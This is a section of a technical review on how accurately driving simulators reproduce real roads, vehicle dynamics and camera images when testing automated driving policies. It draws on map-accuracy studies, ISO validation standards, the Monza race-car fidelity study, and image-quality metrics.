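OpenStreetMap's position errors are typically one to a few metres. *OSM positional accuracy assessment and visualization for different user needs* (Skopeliti and Vasileiadis, 2024) compared OpenStreetMap with land registry data from Western Attica, Greece. Half of the OpenStreetMap points were within 1 metre of the registry's road centrelines, and 90% were within 3 metres. The comparison included only lines that ran inside the registry's road areas, which may have excluded the worst errors. *Quality Assessment of the OpenStreetMap Road Network in Calgary, Alberta* (Kim, Safarzadeh Ramhormozi and Wang, 2023) found an average offset of 2.3 metres from the city's own data. Between 14% and 49% matched to within a metre, depending on the class of road.

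Satellite images give similar errors. *The Use of Semi-Automated Method for Assessing the Horizontal Positional Accuracy* compares road centrelines from Google Earth with 38 km of precise satellite-positioning tracks in the city of Duhok. The root-mean-square error (RMSE, an average that gives large errors extra weight) was 1.53 metres, and the largest error was 7.76 metres. A free map can be much more accurate if its user ties it to a surveyed point. *Assessment of U.S. Department of Transportation Lane-Level Map for Connected Vehicle Applications* (Hu, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) tested a government map tool that works this way and found an accuracy of 17 centimetres, with no error above 30 centimetres.

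Measurements of bends are rarer, and more useful for driving tests. *Evaluation of Automatic Prediction of Small Horizontal Curve Attributes of Mountain Roads* (2022) compares curve radii measured on satellite images with radii measured on site with a laser rangefinder, on two mountain roads in Türkiye. The RMSE was 22.9 metres for 30 curves on a paved road and 16.2 metres for 29 curves on a forest road. Part of the forest-road error may reflect real change, because road workers had widened some of the curves. If a 100-metre radius is measured as 23 metres too large or too small, the sideways acceleration at a given speed comes out about 19% too low or 30% too high. The number of curves the software found also depended on how much the researchers had simplified the line representing the road.

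Accuracy also depends on the method used to find curves. Angmo (2024), in *Automated extraction of horizontal curvature attributes using geospatial data*, tested several methods on evenly spaced survey points and on OpenStreetMap's unevenly spaced ones. The methods were compared by F1 score, which penalises both missed curves and false detections. A chord-based method scored 92% on the survey data but 58% on OpenStreetMap. Spline regression with tuned smoothing fell from 89% to 86%, although its radius estimates transferred less well between datasets.

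Companies that sell scanned roads advertise far smaller errors. *Precise worldwide ultra HD Map Road Data Collection for IPG CarMaker* (Gräfe, 2020), a sales presentation from 3D Mapping Solutions, gives a relative accuracy better than 1 centimetre for the map and better than 1 millimetre for surface height. Relative accuracy, meaning how well nearby points fit together, is the relevant measure for curvature. With independent errors of 1 centimetre and points 10 metres apart, the phantom acceleration at 90 km/h would be 0.15 m/s². But another slide gives a range of 5 millimetres to 5 centimetres depending on the object, and 5 centimetres would mean 0.77 m/s². The presentation includes no independent check, so a buyer should compare the road with a few surveyed points before relying on either figure.

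A virtual road can be less accurate than the scan it was built from. In *Automated Digital Twin Construction for Highway Scenarios Using LiDAR Point Clouds* (2026), Zhao, Bi and colleagues scanned six stretches of highway with a roof-mounted lidar, a laser scanner with a listed accuracy of 3 centimetres. They fitted curves to the left road edge, grouped the lane-marking points into lines and took heights from nearby points. CarMaker loaded the finished roads without manual changes. The average RMSE between the fitted lines and the measured points was 0.74 metres, or 0.88 metres for lane boundaries alone.

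Zhao and colleagues made this comparison with data from the same scans they had used to build the roads. The comparison shows how closely the road fits its source data, and an independent survey could find further errors. They took the motorway ramps, which their car had not driven, from OpenStreetMap and had no measurements to check them against. Where OpenStreetMap had no lane information, their program defaulted to three lanes for a motorway and two for other major roads.

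### One proving ground in three simulators

At ZalaZONE, a proving ground in Hungary, engineers had something better than map coordinates, namely the original construction drawings. Gangel, Hamar and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling the ZalaZONE Proving Ground*, describe how they built the site in CarMaker, PreScan (a simulator from Siemens designed mainly for testing sensors) and Virtual Test Drive, or VTD. The Smart City Zone, an artificial town with unusual junctions, and the Dynamic Platform, a circle of asphalt 300 metres across, gave them particular trouble:

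| | CarMaker 8.1 | PreScan 2019 | VTD 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the drawings | Measured by hand | Traced on screen | Traced on screen |
| Smart City Zone layout | Deviations at a small roundabout and narrow T-junctions | Deviations mostly at junctions, where the program limits the exit radius | Very close, but scenarios run on only 90% of the zone |
| Smart City Zone elevation | In the drawings, but not accurately reproduced | None | None |
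| Dynamic Platform | Wedge-shaped lanes that meet in the centre | Two roundabouts, one inside the other | A visible surface and a hidden road network |

The tools caused many of these deviations. Each builds roads from a limited set of parts, and parts that looked right often did not connect properly for simulated traffic. In CarMaker, the engineers departed from the drawings on some road widths and curve radii to make difficult sections work. Gangel and colleagues warn that the deviating areas can affect driving behaviour and sensor results, but they do not give the deviations in metres and did not test the effect on a policy. They planned to laser-scan the finished site and build a more accurate model from the scan. The software versions are old, so the table does not show what the current products can do.

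All three tools also had difficulty with banked curves. ZalaZONE's high-speed oval is banked so that a car can take its bends at 200 km/h with nobody holding the steering wheel, but on a flat copy the same car would go straight.

### Effects on driving

The closest recent evidence on how road errors affect a car comes from *TerrainForge* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which predicted a real car's pitch (how far its nose points up or down) on 96 stretches of road chosen for their shape. On held-out stretches, the RMSE was 1.03 degrees with a flat road and about 0.25 degrees with a height profile from the car's own positioning data. The difference would probably be smaller on ordinary roads, and no self-driving policy was controlling the car.

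A one-degree error in slope is enough to matter in a braking test. On a one-degree downhill slope, gravity pulls the car forward at about 0.17 m/s². If the brakes would slow the car at 6 m/s² on level ground, the car needs about 1.5 metres more to stop from 90 km/h on the slope, a difference that a simulator with a flat road would miss.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how one policy drives on a map-derived road and on a surveyed copy of the same road. This is surprising, because the experiment needs no real car. Both runs could use the same simulator and vehicle model, so any difference in lane departures or stopping distances would come from the road. Until someone does this, developers have to work out from the geometry which tests a map-derived road is accurate enough for.

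Map coordinates are probably sufficient for checking that the software runs, finding gross faults, and comparing policies in gentle lane keeping, provided that the developer first checks for phantom bends. A plot of the sideways acceleration a car would need to follow the virtual road at the test speed is enough to find them. Developers who have logs from the real road can also compare curvatures without a survey, because a car's turning rate divided by its speed is approximately the curvature of its path. If the whole virtual road is offset by two metres, a policy that steers by lane markings is unaffected, since the simulated markings move with the road. The same offset can put a car in the wrong lane if the policy finds its position by satellite and looks up the lane on an accurate map.

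Tests of fast cornering need measured curvature and banking, and braking tests need measured slopes and road friction (the tyres' contribution to grip belongs in the vehicle model). Tests of ride comfort over bumps need a scanned road surface. A paired test, which repeats a simulated drive with a real car on the real road, also needs lane edges with errors smaller than the tolerance for passing. If the car must stay within half a metre of the lane centre to pass, an error of 0.88 metres in the virtual road's lane boundaries could change the result by itself.

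## Vehicle models checked against measured driving

A simulated car may turn, brake or slide differently from the real car, even on a virtual road that matches the real road exactly. The size of the difference depends on the vehicle model, which can range from a single geometric formula to dozens of equations. Adding equations doesn't necessarily make the model more accurate, because each one brings parameters that someone has to measure or guess.

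### Steering geometry and tyre slip

The simplest model in common use is the kinematic bicycle, which the Volvo students used to convert wheel angles into curvature. Its two wheels roll exactly in the direction they point, so for small angles the front-wheel angle needed for a bend of radius $R$ is

$\delta = \frac{L}{R}$

where $L$ is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. Speed, weight and grip do not appear in the formula, so the model car takes a bend equally well at 10 km/h and at 200.

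A real tyre has to slip slightly sideways to produce a sideways force. The slip angle $\alpha$ is the angle between the direction in which the wheel points and the direction in which it travels. The dynamic single-track model still has only two wheels, but it calculates the forces on them. In the linear version, the force at each axle is proportional to its slip angle:

$F_f = C_f\,\alpha_f, \qquad F_r = C_r\,\alpha_r$

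$C_f$ and $C_r$ are the cornering stiffnesses of the front and rear axles. Newton's laws then give the car's sideways motion and its rotation:

$m(\dot v_y + v_x r) = F_f + F_r, \qquad I_z\,\dot r = aF_f - bF_r$

Here $m$ is the car's mass and $I_z$ its resistance to rotation. Its forward and sideways speeds are $v_x$ and $v_y$, and $r$ is the yaw rate, the rate at which it turns. The centre of mass lies a distance $a$ behind the front axle and $b$ ahead of the rear one. The slip angles follow from the motion:

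$\alpha_f = \delta - \frac{v_y + ar}{v_x}, \qquad \alpha_r = \frac{br - v_y}{v_x}$

In a steady bend, $\dot v_y$ and $\dot r$ are zero, and the equations reduce to the kinematic formula plus one term:

$\delta = \frac{L}{R} + K\,\frac{v^2}{gR}, \qquad K = \frac{mg}{L}\left(\frac{b}{C_f} - \frac{a}{C_r}\right)$

$K$ is the understeer gradient, the extra steering the car needs for each g of sideways acceleration because its front tyres slip more than its rear ones.

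Take a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and an understeer gradient of 2 degrees per g, entering a bend of 100 metres' radius at 20 metres per second. The sideways acceleration is $20^2/100 = 4$ m/s², or 0.41 g. The kinematic formula gives a wheel angle of 0.028 radians, or 1.6 degrees, but the car actually needs 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4 degrees. If the wheels stay at 1.6 degrees, the car follows a wider bend:

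$R = \frac{2.8 + 0.0349 \times 400/9.81}{0.028} \approx 150 \text{ metres}$

Over the first 20 metres, a car on an arc moves sideways by roughly $s^2/2R$, where $s$ is the distance driven. This is 2 metres on the intended path and 1.3 metres on the actual one, so after one second the car is about 0.7 metres off the intended path. The real error is slightly larger, because the calculation assumes the car turns at full rate immediately, while its yaw takes a moment to build up. At 10 metres per second, the same wheel angle gives a radius of about 113 metres, and the car is only 0.2 metres off after 20 metres.

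### Grip, load and delay

The linear tyre has no limit, and its force keeps growing with the slip angle. Engineers usually describe a real tyre with the magic formula of Hans Pacejka, a curve that fits tyre measurements well without being derived from the physics of rubber:

$F = D\sin\left(C\arctan\left(B\alpha - E(B\alpha - \arctan B\alpha)\right)\right)$

$D$ is the peak force, and $B$, $C$ and $E$ set the shape of the curve. For an illustrative tyre with $B = 10$ per radian, $C = 1.5$ and $E = 0$, the forces as a share of the peak are:

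| Slip angle | Magic formula | Linear tyre with the same initial slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 5° | 0.88 | 1.31 |
| 10° | 1.00 | 2.62 |

At a slip angle of 2 degrees, a linear tyre model overestimates the force by 8%, which may not matter. At 10 degrees, its force is more than two and a half times what the real tyre can produce. A simulated car with linear tyres can't skid, so the simulator may pass a policy whose emergency swerve would send the real car off the road.

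The peak force also depends on how heavily the tyre is loaded. In a bend, load moves from the inner wheels to the outer ones by

$\Delta F_z = \frac{m\,a_y\,h}{t}$

where $a_y$ is the sideways acceleration, $h$ the height of the centre of mass and $t$ the distance between the left and right wheels. For a 1,500 kg car with $h = 0.55$ and $t = 1.55$ metres, cornering at 4 m/s² moves about 2,100 newtons, nearly 30% of what the inner wheels carried on the straight. A tyre's grip grows more slowly than its load, so the outer wheels gain less grip than the inner wheels lose. A single-track model has no left and right wheels and can't show this.

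Multibody models treat the chassis and each wheel as separate masses joined by springs and dampers. Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Motion Control*, describe one for a race car, with 14 degrees of freedom and 35 state variables. The force between the suspension and the body at each wheel is the sum of four parts:

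$F_c = F_s + F_d + F_{ar} + F_a$

The first two come from the spring and the damper. $F_{ar}$ comes from the anti-roll bar, which links the left and right wheels and resists leaning. $F_a$ is the lifting or squatting force that the suspension's geometry produces when the tyre pushes sideways or forwards. With these parts, the model car's lean, dive and tyre loads all change gradually.

An automated car also has a steering motor between the computer and the wheels. Sagmeister and colleagues model it as a pure delay $T$ followed by a first-order lag with time constant $\tau$:

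$\tau\,\dot\delta(t) + \delta(t) = \delta_{\text{cmd}}(t - T)$

The steering angle starts to change $T$ seconds after the command and completes 63% of the change in the next $\tau$ seconds. If $T$ and $\tau$ are both 0.1 seconds, a car at 20 metres per second travels two metres before the angle starts to change, and another two before 63% of the change is complete.

### What Unity and CarMaker contain

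Unity's standard wheel runs on PhysX, a physics engine from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Unity lists the PhysX vehicle kit in its 2022.3 release as version 4.1. NVIDIA's *Vehicles* documents a later version but describes the physical models as largely unchanged. The kit models the car as a single rigid body and also as a set of sprung masses, one for each wheel. At each step, it finds the road under every wheel and calculates how far the suspension is compressed. It uses the compression to calculate the suspension force, and that force to calculate the load on the tyre. It then calculates the tyre force from the load, slip and friction, and the sum of all the forces moves the body. This is more detailed than a single-track model because each wheel has its own load.

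Unity's tyre model is simple. According to *Wheel collider friction*, the force rises with slip to a peak and then falls to a steady value, with separate curves for forward and sideways slip. Each curve is a two-piece spline. Unity's *Wheel collider component reference* gives default values that place the peak at a slip of 0.4 and the steady value, which is half the peak, at 0.8. These defaults are generic, so a developer who wants to model a particular tyre has to fit the curves to measurements of it. The wheel also ignores the friction settings of Unity's surface materials, so giving the road an icy material doesn't change how the car drives unless a script changes the wheels' friction too.

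For simulated vehicles, Unity recommends applying the wheel forces slightly below the car's centre of mass, whereas real tyre forces act at the road. Raising the point makes the car hard to tip over, which is useful in a game. It also removes most of the car's leaning, so little load shifts to the outer wheels in corners. The wheel's listed settings don't include a steering motor's delay, so the developer has to add it separately.

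NVIDIA warns that the tyre model tends to oscillate at very low speeds, so the kit replaces the tyre forces with a constraint that brings the car smoothly to rest. This is harmless in most tests, but it could matter in a braking test that the car passes by a few centimetres. Developers can also replace parts of the kit, and NVIDIA gives a Pacejka tyre as an example. Unity's default tyre is therefore crude, but developers can use a better one if they work outside the standard wheel.

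CarMaker offers two suspension models, according to IPG Automotive's 2019 brochure. One looks up the wheel's position in tables, based on compression, roll and steering. The other models the individual links and their rubber bushings. The steering model covers the column, the rack and the power assistance, and the detailed brake model includes the booster, cylinders, pump, valves and the volume of the brake lines. The documentation for CarSim, a similar program that Wang and colleagues coupled to CARLA, also lists springs with internal friction and wheels that change angle under load.

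All these parts need data from a particular car. If the user doesn't have the tyre's measurements and loads a similar tyre from a library, CarMaker will simulate a car with the wrong tyres, however detailed its calculations are. The user can find out how much this matters only by comparing the model with a real car.

### Replaying a measured manoeuvre

Engineers usually check a vehicle model with an open-loop test. A driver or steering robot performs a fixed manoeuvre in the real car, and engineers give the model the same input and compare the two responses. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has standardised several such checks. The basic one, ISO 19364 (ISO, 2016), covers steady cornering. The car either drives round a circle, normally of 100 metres' radius, at increasing speeds up to the limit, or holds a constant speed while the steering angle slowly increases. Engineers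 test the real car at least three times and compare its sideways acceleration, steering-wheel angle, roll angle and sideslip angle (the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel) with the model's.

Testers decide whether the model passes by plotting one quantity against another, such as steering-wheel angle against sideways acceleration. The measured points must fall within a set tolerance of the simulated curve. The example car above needs 1.6 degrees of steering at the front wheels to drive round the circle very slowly and 2.4 degrees at a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². A kinematic bicycle model gives 1.6 degrees at every speed, so it would fail under any sensible tolerance. But steady cornering leaves large parts of a model untested. ISO notes that moments of inertia have no effect in this test and shock absorbers are not significant.

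ISO 19365, also from ISO (2016), covers a more violent manoeuvre called sine with dwell. Over about two seconds, a robot steers one way and then the other in a sine wave at 0.7 cycles per second, holding the wheel still for half a second at the second peak. The robot repeats this with increasing steering angles, starting to the left in one series and to the right in the other. Regulators use this test for electronic stability control (ESC), which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Engineers compare the simulated and measured steering-wheel angle, yaw rate and sideways acceleration at a few specified moments, and the run in which ESC first intervenes. The tyre model has to reproduce the loss of sideways force at large slip angles, and the vehicle model should first pass the steady-cornering test. ISO confirmed the standard as current in 2023.

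A newer draft, ISO (2025), covers the weave test, a gentle side-to-side steering motion at 100 km/h. It proposes a tolerance of 15% for each of 21 values, including steering friction and the delay between steering and yaw. In the draft's worked example, a model fails on six of them. One is the yaw delay, which is 0.078 seconds in the real car and 0.067 in the model. ISO divides the difference by the simulated value, which gives an error of 16.4%. Dividing by the measured value would have given 14.1%, and the model would have passed on that value. The draft justifies its choice by the lower noise in simulated values, but this method penalises a model more for a value that is too low than for one that is too high by the same amount.

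The draft also allows the parties to agree on other tolerances. If a model fails, they may improve it or justify a looser limit. A related draft standard for sudden steering (ISO, 2020) also lets tolerances vary with the application. A claim that a model was "validated to the ISO standard" therefore means little unless the developer also states the tolerances.

Both 2016 standards forbid adjusting the input data to get a better match, except to adapt it to test conditions such as road friction. They also warn that each test covers only a small part of a car's handling. A draft of ISO 19364 circulated in 2015 also said that too little was known about how a car's dynamic properties relate to avoiding accidents, but the published version leaves this out.

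### Errors that feedback hides or magnifies

A driving policy constantly corrects the car's course, which doesn't happen in a replay, and this changes which model errors matter. Suppose a simple controller steers the example car round the 100-metre bend. It applies the 1.6 degrees of steering that the kinematic model predicts, plus 2 degrees for every metre of lateral error. In a kinematic simulator, the car follows the path exactly. The real car needs another 0.8 degrees, which the controller adds only when the car is 0.4 metres off its path. If the test allows half a metre, the car passes by 0.1 metres. With the same model error, a controller that adds 8 degrees per metre would keep the car within 0.1 metres of its path.

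However, the stronger controller is more sensitive to delay. If a car swings from side to side every two seconds, a delay of 0.1 seconds makes each correction a twentieth of a cycle late. A strong correction that comes late pushes the car past the centre and makes the next swing larger. When the car drives in a steady circle, the steering hardly changes, so a test there would not reveal that the model omits a 0.1-second delay.

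The ISO comparisons can leave the steering motor untested. In the weave test and in the 2020 draft, engineers feed the measured steering-wheel angle into the vehicle model, so the comparison excludes any delay between the computer's command and the wheel's movement. A model can therefore pass without simulating the steering motor, which an automated car needs in order to steer. The standards were written for cars with human drivers, so a developer of driving policies has to test the steering motor separately.

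Sagmeister and colleagues, citing earlier work in control theory, consider it infeasible to infer closed-loop behaviour from open-loop results. They found no earlier study of how a vehicle model's level of detail affects an automated controller in a closed loop, so they ran one.

### One lap of Monza

The measured data came from an Indy Autonomous Challenge race at Monza, Italy, in June 2023. A driverless Dallara AV-21, run by a team from the Technical University of Munich, reached 267 km/h and sideways accelerations of up to 15 m/s², nearly four times the example car's. Sagmeister and colleagues compared the team's fastest lap with a simulation that used the same driving software and settings with a simulated car.

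The simulation replayed the target trajectories from the recording, so the controller had the same path to follow as in the race. The controller calculated steering and acceleration commands, the vehicle model computed the car's motion, and simulated sensors sent the new position to the controller's own estimator. A separate program added the forces due to the track's slopes and banking. The experiment used no camera or planning software, so it tests only path following, which is one part of what a complete driving policy does.

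The 14-degree-of-freedom model served as the base. The researchers had the car's set-up data but lacked its tyre data and exact suspension geometry, so they started from the parameters of a high-performance road tyre and scaled them until the simulated car, with the controller in the loop, behaved like the recorded one. They then made five simplified versions of the model and two with slightly changed parameters, without changing the controller.

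Their first measure was the maximum lateral error, the furthest the car got from its target path during the lap. They did not use the average because this controller deliberately lets the car wander within a safe corridor. The second measure compares the whole lap:

$d_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{s_{\max}}\int_0^{s_{\max}} \left(d(s) - d_{\text{ref}}(s)\right)^2\,|d_{\text{ref}}(s)|\,ds$

Here $d(s)$ is the simulated car's lateral error at distance $s$ along the track, and $d_{\text{ref}}(s)$ is the reference error, for example the real car's. The last factor gives more weight to places where the reference car was far off its path.

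Before comparing models, Sagmeister and colleagues ran the base model 30 times with sensor noise and 30 times without, changing nothing between runs. Removing the noise reduced the spread of the results by a factor of 2.8, but they still varied. This is because the programs in the simulation run in parallel and exchange messages at slightly different times, and the controller's optimiser doesn't always return the same answer. Because of this variation, the team ran every model 30 times on the recorded lap.

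In a second experiment, they scaled the speed up and down to test the simplifications closer to the limit and further from it, with five runs per setting and no sensor noise. No real car had driven those laps, so they used the base model as the reference. In total they made more than 550 runs.

| Version | Difference from the real maximum lateral error | Effect of harder cornering, relative to the base model |
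|---|---|---|
| Base model | About 0.1 m | Reference |
| 10% less downforce | About 0.1 m | Difference grows |
| No actuator delay | About 0.1 m | Little change until close to the limit |
| No load transfer | About 0.2 m | Difference grows |
| Magic formula with only four parameters per direction | 0.3 to 0.4 m | No clear trend |
| Linear tyres | 0.3 to 0.4 m | Difference grows |
| Single-track | 0.3 to 0.4 m | Difference grows, but does not shrink at low acceleration |
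| 10% less tyre grip and stiffness | Error tends to be too large | Largest difference near the limit |

The differences of 0.3 to 0.4 metres are more than 40% of the real value, so the real car's maximum error was at most about 0.75 metres. Differences of this size are enough to change a test verdict. Under an error limit of half a metre, the real car would have failed, as would the base model at roughly 0.65 metres, but a single-track model at 0.35 to 0.45 metres would have passed. Nobody set such a limit at Monza.

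Every version except the one with less grip also tended to underestimate the real car's maximum error, which can make the car seem safer than it is. The maximum always came at the same point on the track, and Sagmeister and colleagues suspect a local cause missing from the simulator, such as wind or dirt on the road. When they tuned the base model to match that point, it fitted the rest of the lap much worse.

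Over the whole lap, the version with linear tyres was the worst, with a disparity three times that of the base model. The version without load transfer did about 9% better than the base model on average, but its maximum error was twice as large, so ranking models by a single number can be misleading.

Near the limit, reducing grip by 10% produced more than 18 times the disparity of any simplification to the model's structure. The disparity squares the differences, so this corresponds to a factor of about four in metres, which is still large for such a small change. The reference was the base model, not measured driving. Tyre grip varies with temperature, wear and the road surface, and few developers know it to within 10%. At low acceleration, however, the version with less grip was the closest of all to the base model.

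Sagmeister and colleagues advise against single-track models and linear tyres for evaluating controllers. They accept the simpler magic formula when full tyre data is missing, and think detailed suspension geometry is usually not worth the effort. They also recommend always modelling the actuators. The version without actuator delay matched the real maximum error about as well as the base model, but it did not come closer to the base model in gentler driving, as most of the other versions did.

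### The limits of the Monza result

The 30 simulated laps show how much the simulation varies, but the real data covers only one lap, so the real car's variation is unknown. If the real car's maximum error changed by 0.1 metres from lap to lap, the base model's average miss would be within the car's normal variation.

The more serious problem is that Sagmeister and colleagues fitted the base model to the same lap on which they tested it. They were open about this, and it suited their purpose of comparing simplifications, but it means the 0.1 metres measures only how well the model fits that lap. Testing its predictions would require a second lap, or preferably a second track. This is why ISO has a rule against adjusting inputs to get a better match. The fitting also favoured the base model over the simplified ones, because the researchers derived the simpler tyre models mathematically from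 the fitted one without refitting them to the recording. A single-track model with its own best parameters might have come closer to the real car, at least on this lap.

The controller was unusually robust because it was designed to tolerate disturbances and errors in its own model of the car. Sagmeister and colleagues expect larger differences between the vehicle models with a less robust controller. A learned policy that turns images into steering may react to an unexpected drift in ways that no path-following controller would.

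They also expect similar trends in other vehicles, but a very stiff race car with strong downforce is not very representative of a family car. A softer car leans more and takes longer to settle, so load transfer and suspension may matter more than they did at Monza. However, a family car rarely corners near its limit, where most of the differences were greatest.

A later study, *Beyond the Plane* (2026), uses data from the same type of car, a full-size AV-21, to test a method for adding hills and banking to flat vehicle models. Its main comparison replaces the car and controller with a point mass that follows the road perfectly, so that control errors can't be confused with errors in the road forces. It then runs a closed-loop comparison with a more complete car. This order makes sense for any simulator, because a closed-loop mismatch alone doesn't show which part caused it.

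### Evidence from less extreme driving

Newer work has moved towards longer and stricter replays. *A Probabilistic Lateral Motion Prediction Model with Improved Response Fidelity* (2026) uses 46 measured drives, 44 lane changes and two slaloms, to develop a motion model for vehicle-in-the-loop testing. It keeps six of the drives out of training and model selection. It evaluates the model on two separate tasks. In the first, the model predicts the next hundredth of a second from the car's measured state, and the new measurement corrects it before the next step. In the second, the model gets measurements only at the start and then runs without correction for more than four seconds, and in one case for 24 seconds, through acceleration, a lane change near 100 km/h and the recovery.

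Only the free run resembles a simulator. If a model's sideways speed is off by 5 centimetres per second, its position is off by half a millimetre after one 0.01-second step, but by 1.2 metres after 24 seconds if the error stays in the same direction. A small one-step error is therefore weak evidence that a model will stay accurate over a whole test.

*Spatial Envelope MPC* (2025) compares a vehicle model with a recording of a person driving round a track. The researchers gave the model the recorded inputs and the same starting state. On one of two selected sections, the model's path stayed within 45 centimetres of the real one. An error that large would take up most of a half-metre tolerance, but a policy that could react to the drift would have corrected some of it. The real vehicle oscillated at about 2.5 cycles per second at the start of a section, probably because of its suspension.

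The documentation for CarMaker, CARLA and Unity is a poor substitute for such measurements. IPG Automotive's brochure offers two proofs of CarMaker's quality: its wide use in the industry, and official approvals of stability control for vehicle variants, in which simulation replaces some physical tests. The approvals are better evidence than popularity, but they concern variants of a tested car in one kind of manoeuvre, and the brochure gives no measured errors. ISO has become more cautious about variants. Its 2016 standards aim to validate a tool for variants of the tested vehicle, while the 2025 draft does not cover extending the result to further variants.

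Wang and colleagues ran their coupled CARLA and CarSim simulators through 10,080 combinations of vehicle, friction, manoeuvre, speed, scene and lighting, and scored the twelve video world models against CarSim's motion. None reached 92% of the reference score for dynamic consistency, though ten came within 20% of the reference score on the simpler trajectory measures. CarSim is a reasonable reference for finding gross errors in generated video, but a high score would only show agreement with CarSim, which may not match a given car.

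*DynLimit* (2026), a benchmark for driving near the handling limit, treats reporting the vehicle, actuator and simulation settings as part of the measurement. Publishing these settings at least lets other researchers repeat a test with different values. Developers can also vary the settings when testing their own policies, and tyre grip is the obvious one to vary first.

In the earlier example with the weaker controller, reducing the stiffness of all the tyres by 10% raises the understeer gradient from 2 to 2.2 degrees per g, and the car runs about 5 centimetres wider. Hardly any verdict would depend on those 5 centimetres. In an emergency stop from 90 km/h, lowering the friction coefficient from 0.9 to 0.81 lengthens the braking distance from about 35 to 39 metres. If the simulated car stops two metres short of the obstacle, the developer has to measure the real tyres and road before trusting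 the pass.

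## Rendered images and simulated traffic checked against recordings

Engineers can use a recorded drive to test a simulator's images and traffic as well as its vehicle model. They can compare the recorded camera images and the movements of surrounding traffic with what the simulator produces in the same situation. But the recording covers only one drive, which a policy under test rarely repeats exactly.

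### How a game engine draws a camera image

A game engine stores the scene as surfaces made of triangles and projects them into an ideal pinhole camera. A point $X$ metres to the right of the camera's axis and $Z$ metres ahead lands at the horizontal pixel position

$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z} + c$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $c$ the centre of the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a lane marking 1.8 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead appears 90 pixels right of centre. The engine keeps the nearest surface at each pixel and calculates its colour from the texture, the lights and the shadows.

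A real camera adds errors to its images. Its lens bends straight lines and darkens the corners of the image. Its sensor counts photons, and a count that averages $N$ varies randomly by about $\sqrt{N}$, so a bright pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 1% and a dark one that collects 100 by about 10%. The exposure adjusts with a delay, which can leave the first frames after a tunnel almost white. Rendering engines can approximate many of these effects, but a developer has to switch them on and fit them to the particular camera. Spray, drops on the windscreen, a dirty lens and worn lane markings take even more work to simulate.

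Lambertenghi and colleagues covered the floor of their Unity test track with 48-megapixel photographs of the real floor, but they still list sensor noise and changing light among the things that simulated input fails to capture. Camera perception is the most common research target in their 2026 mapping, covered by 56 of the 235 studies. Of the studies that try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, only six model the camera itself, while 26 use diffusion models or generative adversarial networks, both types of neural network, to generate or alter image content.

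### Pixels, detectors and steering commands

The simplest comparison averages the squared differences between the pixels of a real image and a rendered image of the same view. This mean squared error can be small even when the renderer makes a dangerous mistake. With the same focal length, a pedestrian 40 metres away fills about 500 pixels, or 0.06% of a 1280 × 704 image. If the renderer omits the pedestrian and those pixels change by 100 brightness levels out of 255, the mean squared error is about 6. If it draws the pedestrian correctly but makes the whole image 5 levels too bright, the error is 25.

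Engineers can instead run an object detector on both images and compare what it finds. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which describes a network that generates driving video, reports both kinds of score. When the developers replaced one component with a faster one, the Fréchet video distance, a measure of how far a set of videos departs from real footage, nearly doubled, from 24.8 to 45.4. But the vehicle detector's score fell only from 0.400 to 0.376, and the lane detector's from 0.828 to 0.813. The comparison gives no detector scores for the real clips, so it does not show how much less accurate the detectors are on generated video than on real video.

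The third comparison, which is closest to the purpose of the test, gives the policy both the rendered and the recorded image and compares its commands. The average difference between the commands can still mislead. Suppose the policy steers half a degree too far left on every rendered image of a straight road, and corrects by 2 degrees for each metre of lateral error. The car settles 0.25 metres left of the centre, where the error and the correction cancel. If the half-degree error instead switches sides from one frame to the next, the mean squared difference is the same, but the car barely leaves its line. Persistent errors matter most, which is one reason offline prediction error is an uncertain guide to driving.

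### Translated images, and whether quality scores predict behaviour

Developers can train a network to make simulated images look like real ones, rather than modelling the camera. Two well-known networks for this are pix2pix and CycleGAN. Pix2pix learns from matched pairs, such as a photograph and a map that labels each pixel as road, vehicle or sky. CycleGAN, which needs no pairs, learns to translate in both directions, and training penalises it if an image translated to the other style and back differs from the original. Both networks can leave out objects or blend them together.

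Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving Testing*, examined whether 13 existing image-quality scores show when this repainting helps. They used 1,064 pairs of street images from KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car, and its Unity copy, Virtual KITTI. They also used 197 hand-aligned pairs from a small-scale car on an indoor track and its simulator. The detector YOLOv3 looked for vehicles in the street images, and the steering network DAVE-2 processed the track images. For each task, the researchers saved both translators at three stages of training, which gave six sets of translated images. They then correlated each quality score with the detector's and steering network's errors, relative to their errors on real images.

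The table gives the range of each score's correlation with prediction error across the three training stages. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) and SSIM (structural similarity) rise as two images become more alike, so they should correlate negatively with error if they are useful. The researchers' own score, in the last row, rises as images become less alike, so its correlation should be positive.

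| Score | Detection, CycleGAN | Detection, pix2pix | Steering, CycleGAN | Steering, pix2pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | −0.09 to 0.08 | 0.30 to 0.35 | −0.45 to −0.33 | −0.12 to −0.08 |
| SSIM | −0.03 to 0.06 | 0.18 to 0.26 | −0.39 to −0.28 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Difference in vehicle or road pixels | 0.15 to 0.33 | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.42 |

PSNR predicted steering errors moderately well on CycleGAN's images. On pix2pix's street images, however, higher PSNR, which should indicate a better image, tended to go with larger detection errors. A developer who chose an image translator by PSNR alone could easily choose the worse one.

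The researchers' own score uses a network that labels each pixel. It compares the labels before and after translation, but only for the class that matters to the task (vehicles for the detector, road for the steering network). It was the only score whose correlations all had the right sign. Even its best correlation, 0.57, accounts for only about a third of the variation in detection error.

Three of the 13 scores rate a whole set of images at once. One of them, the Fréchet inception distance, correlated at 0.64 with steering error but only 0.24 with detection error. Both figures are very uncertain because each task had only six translated sets.

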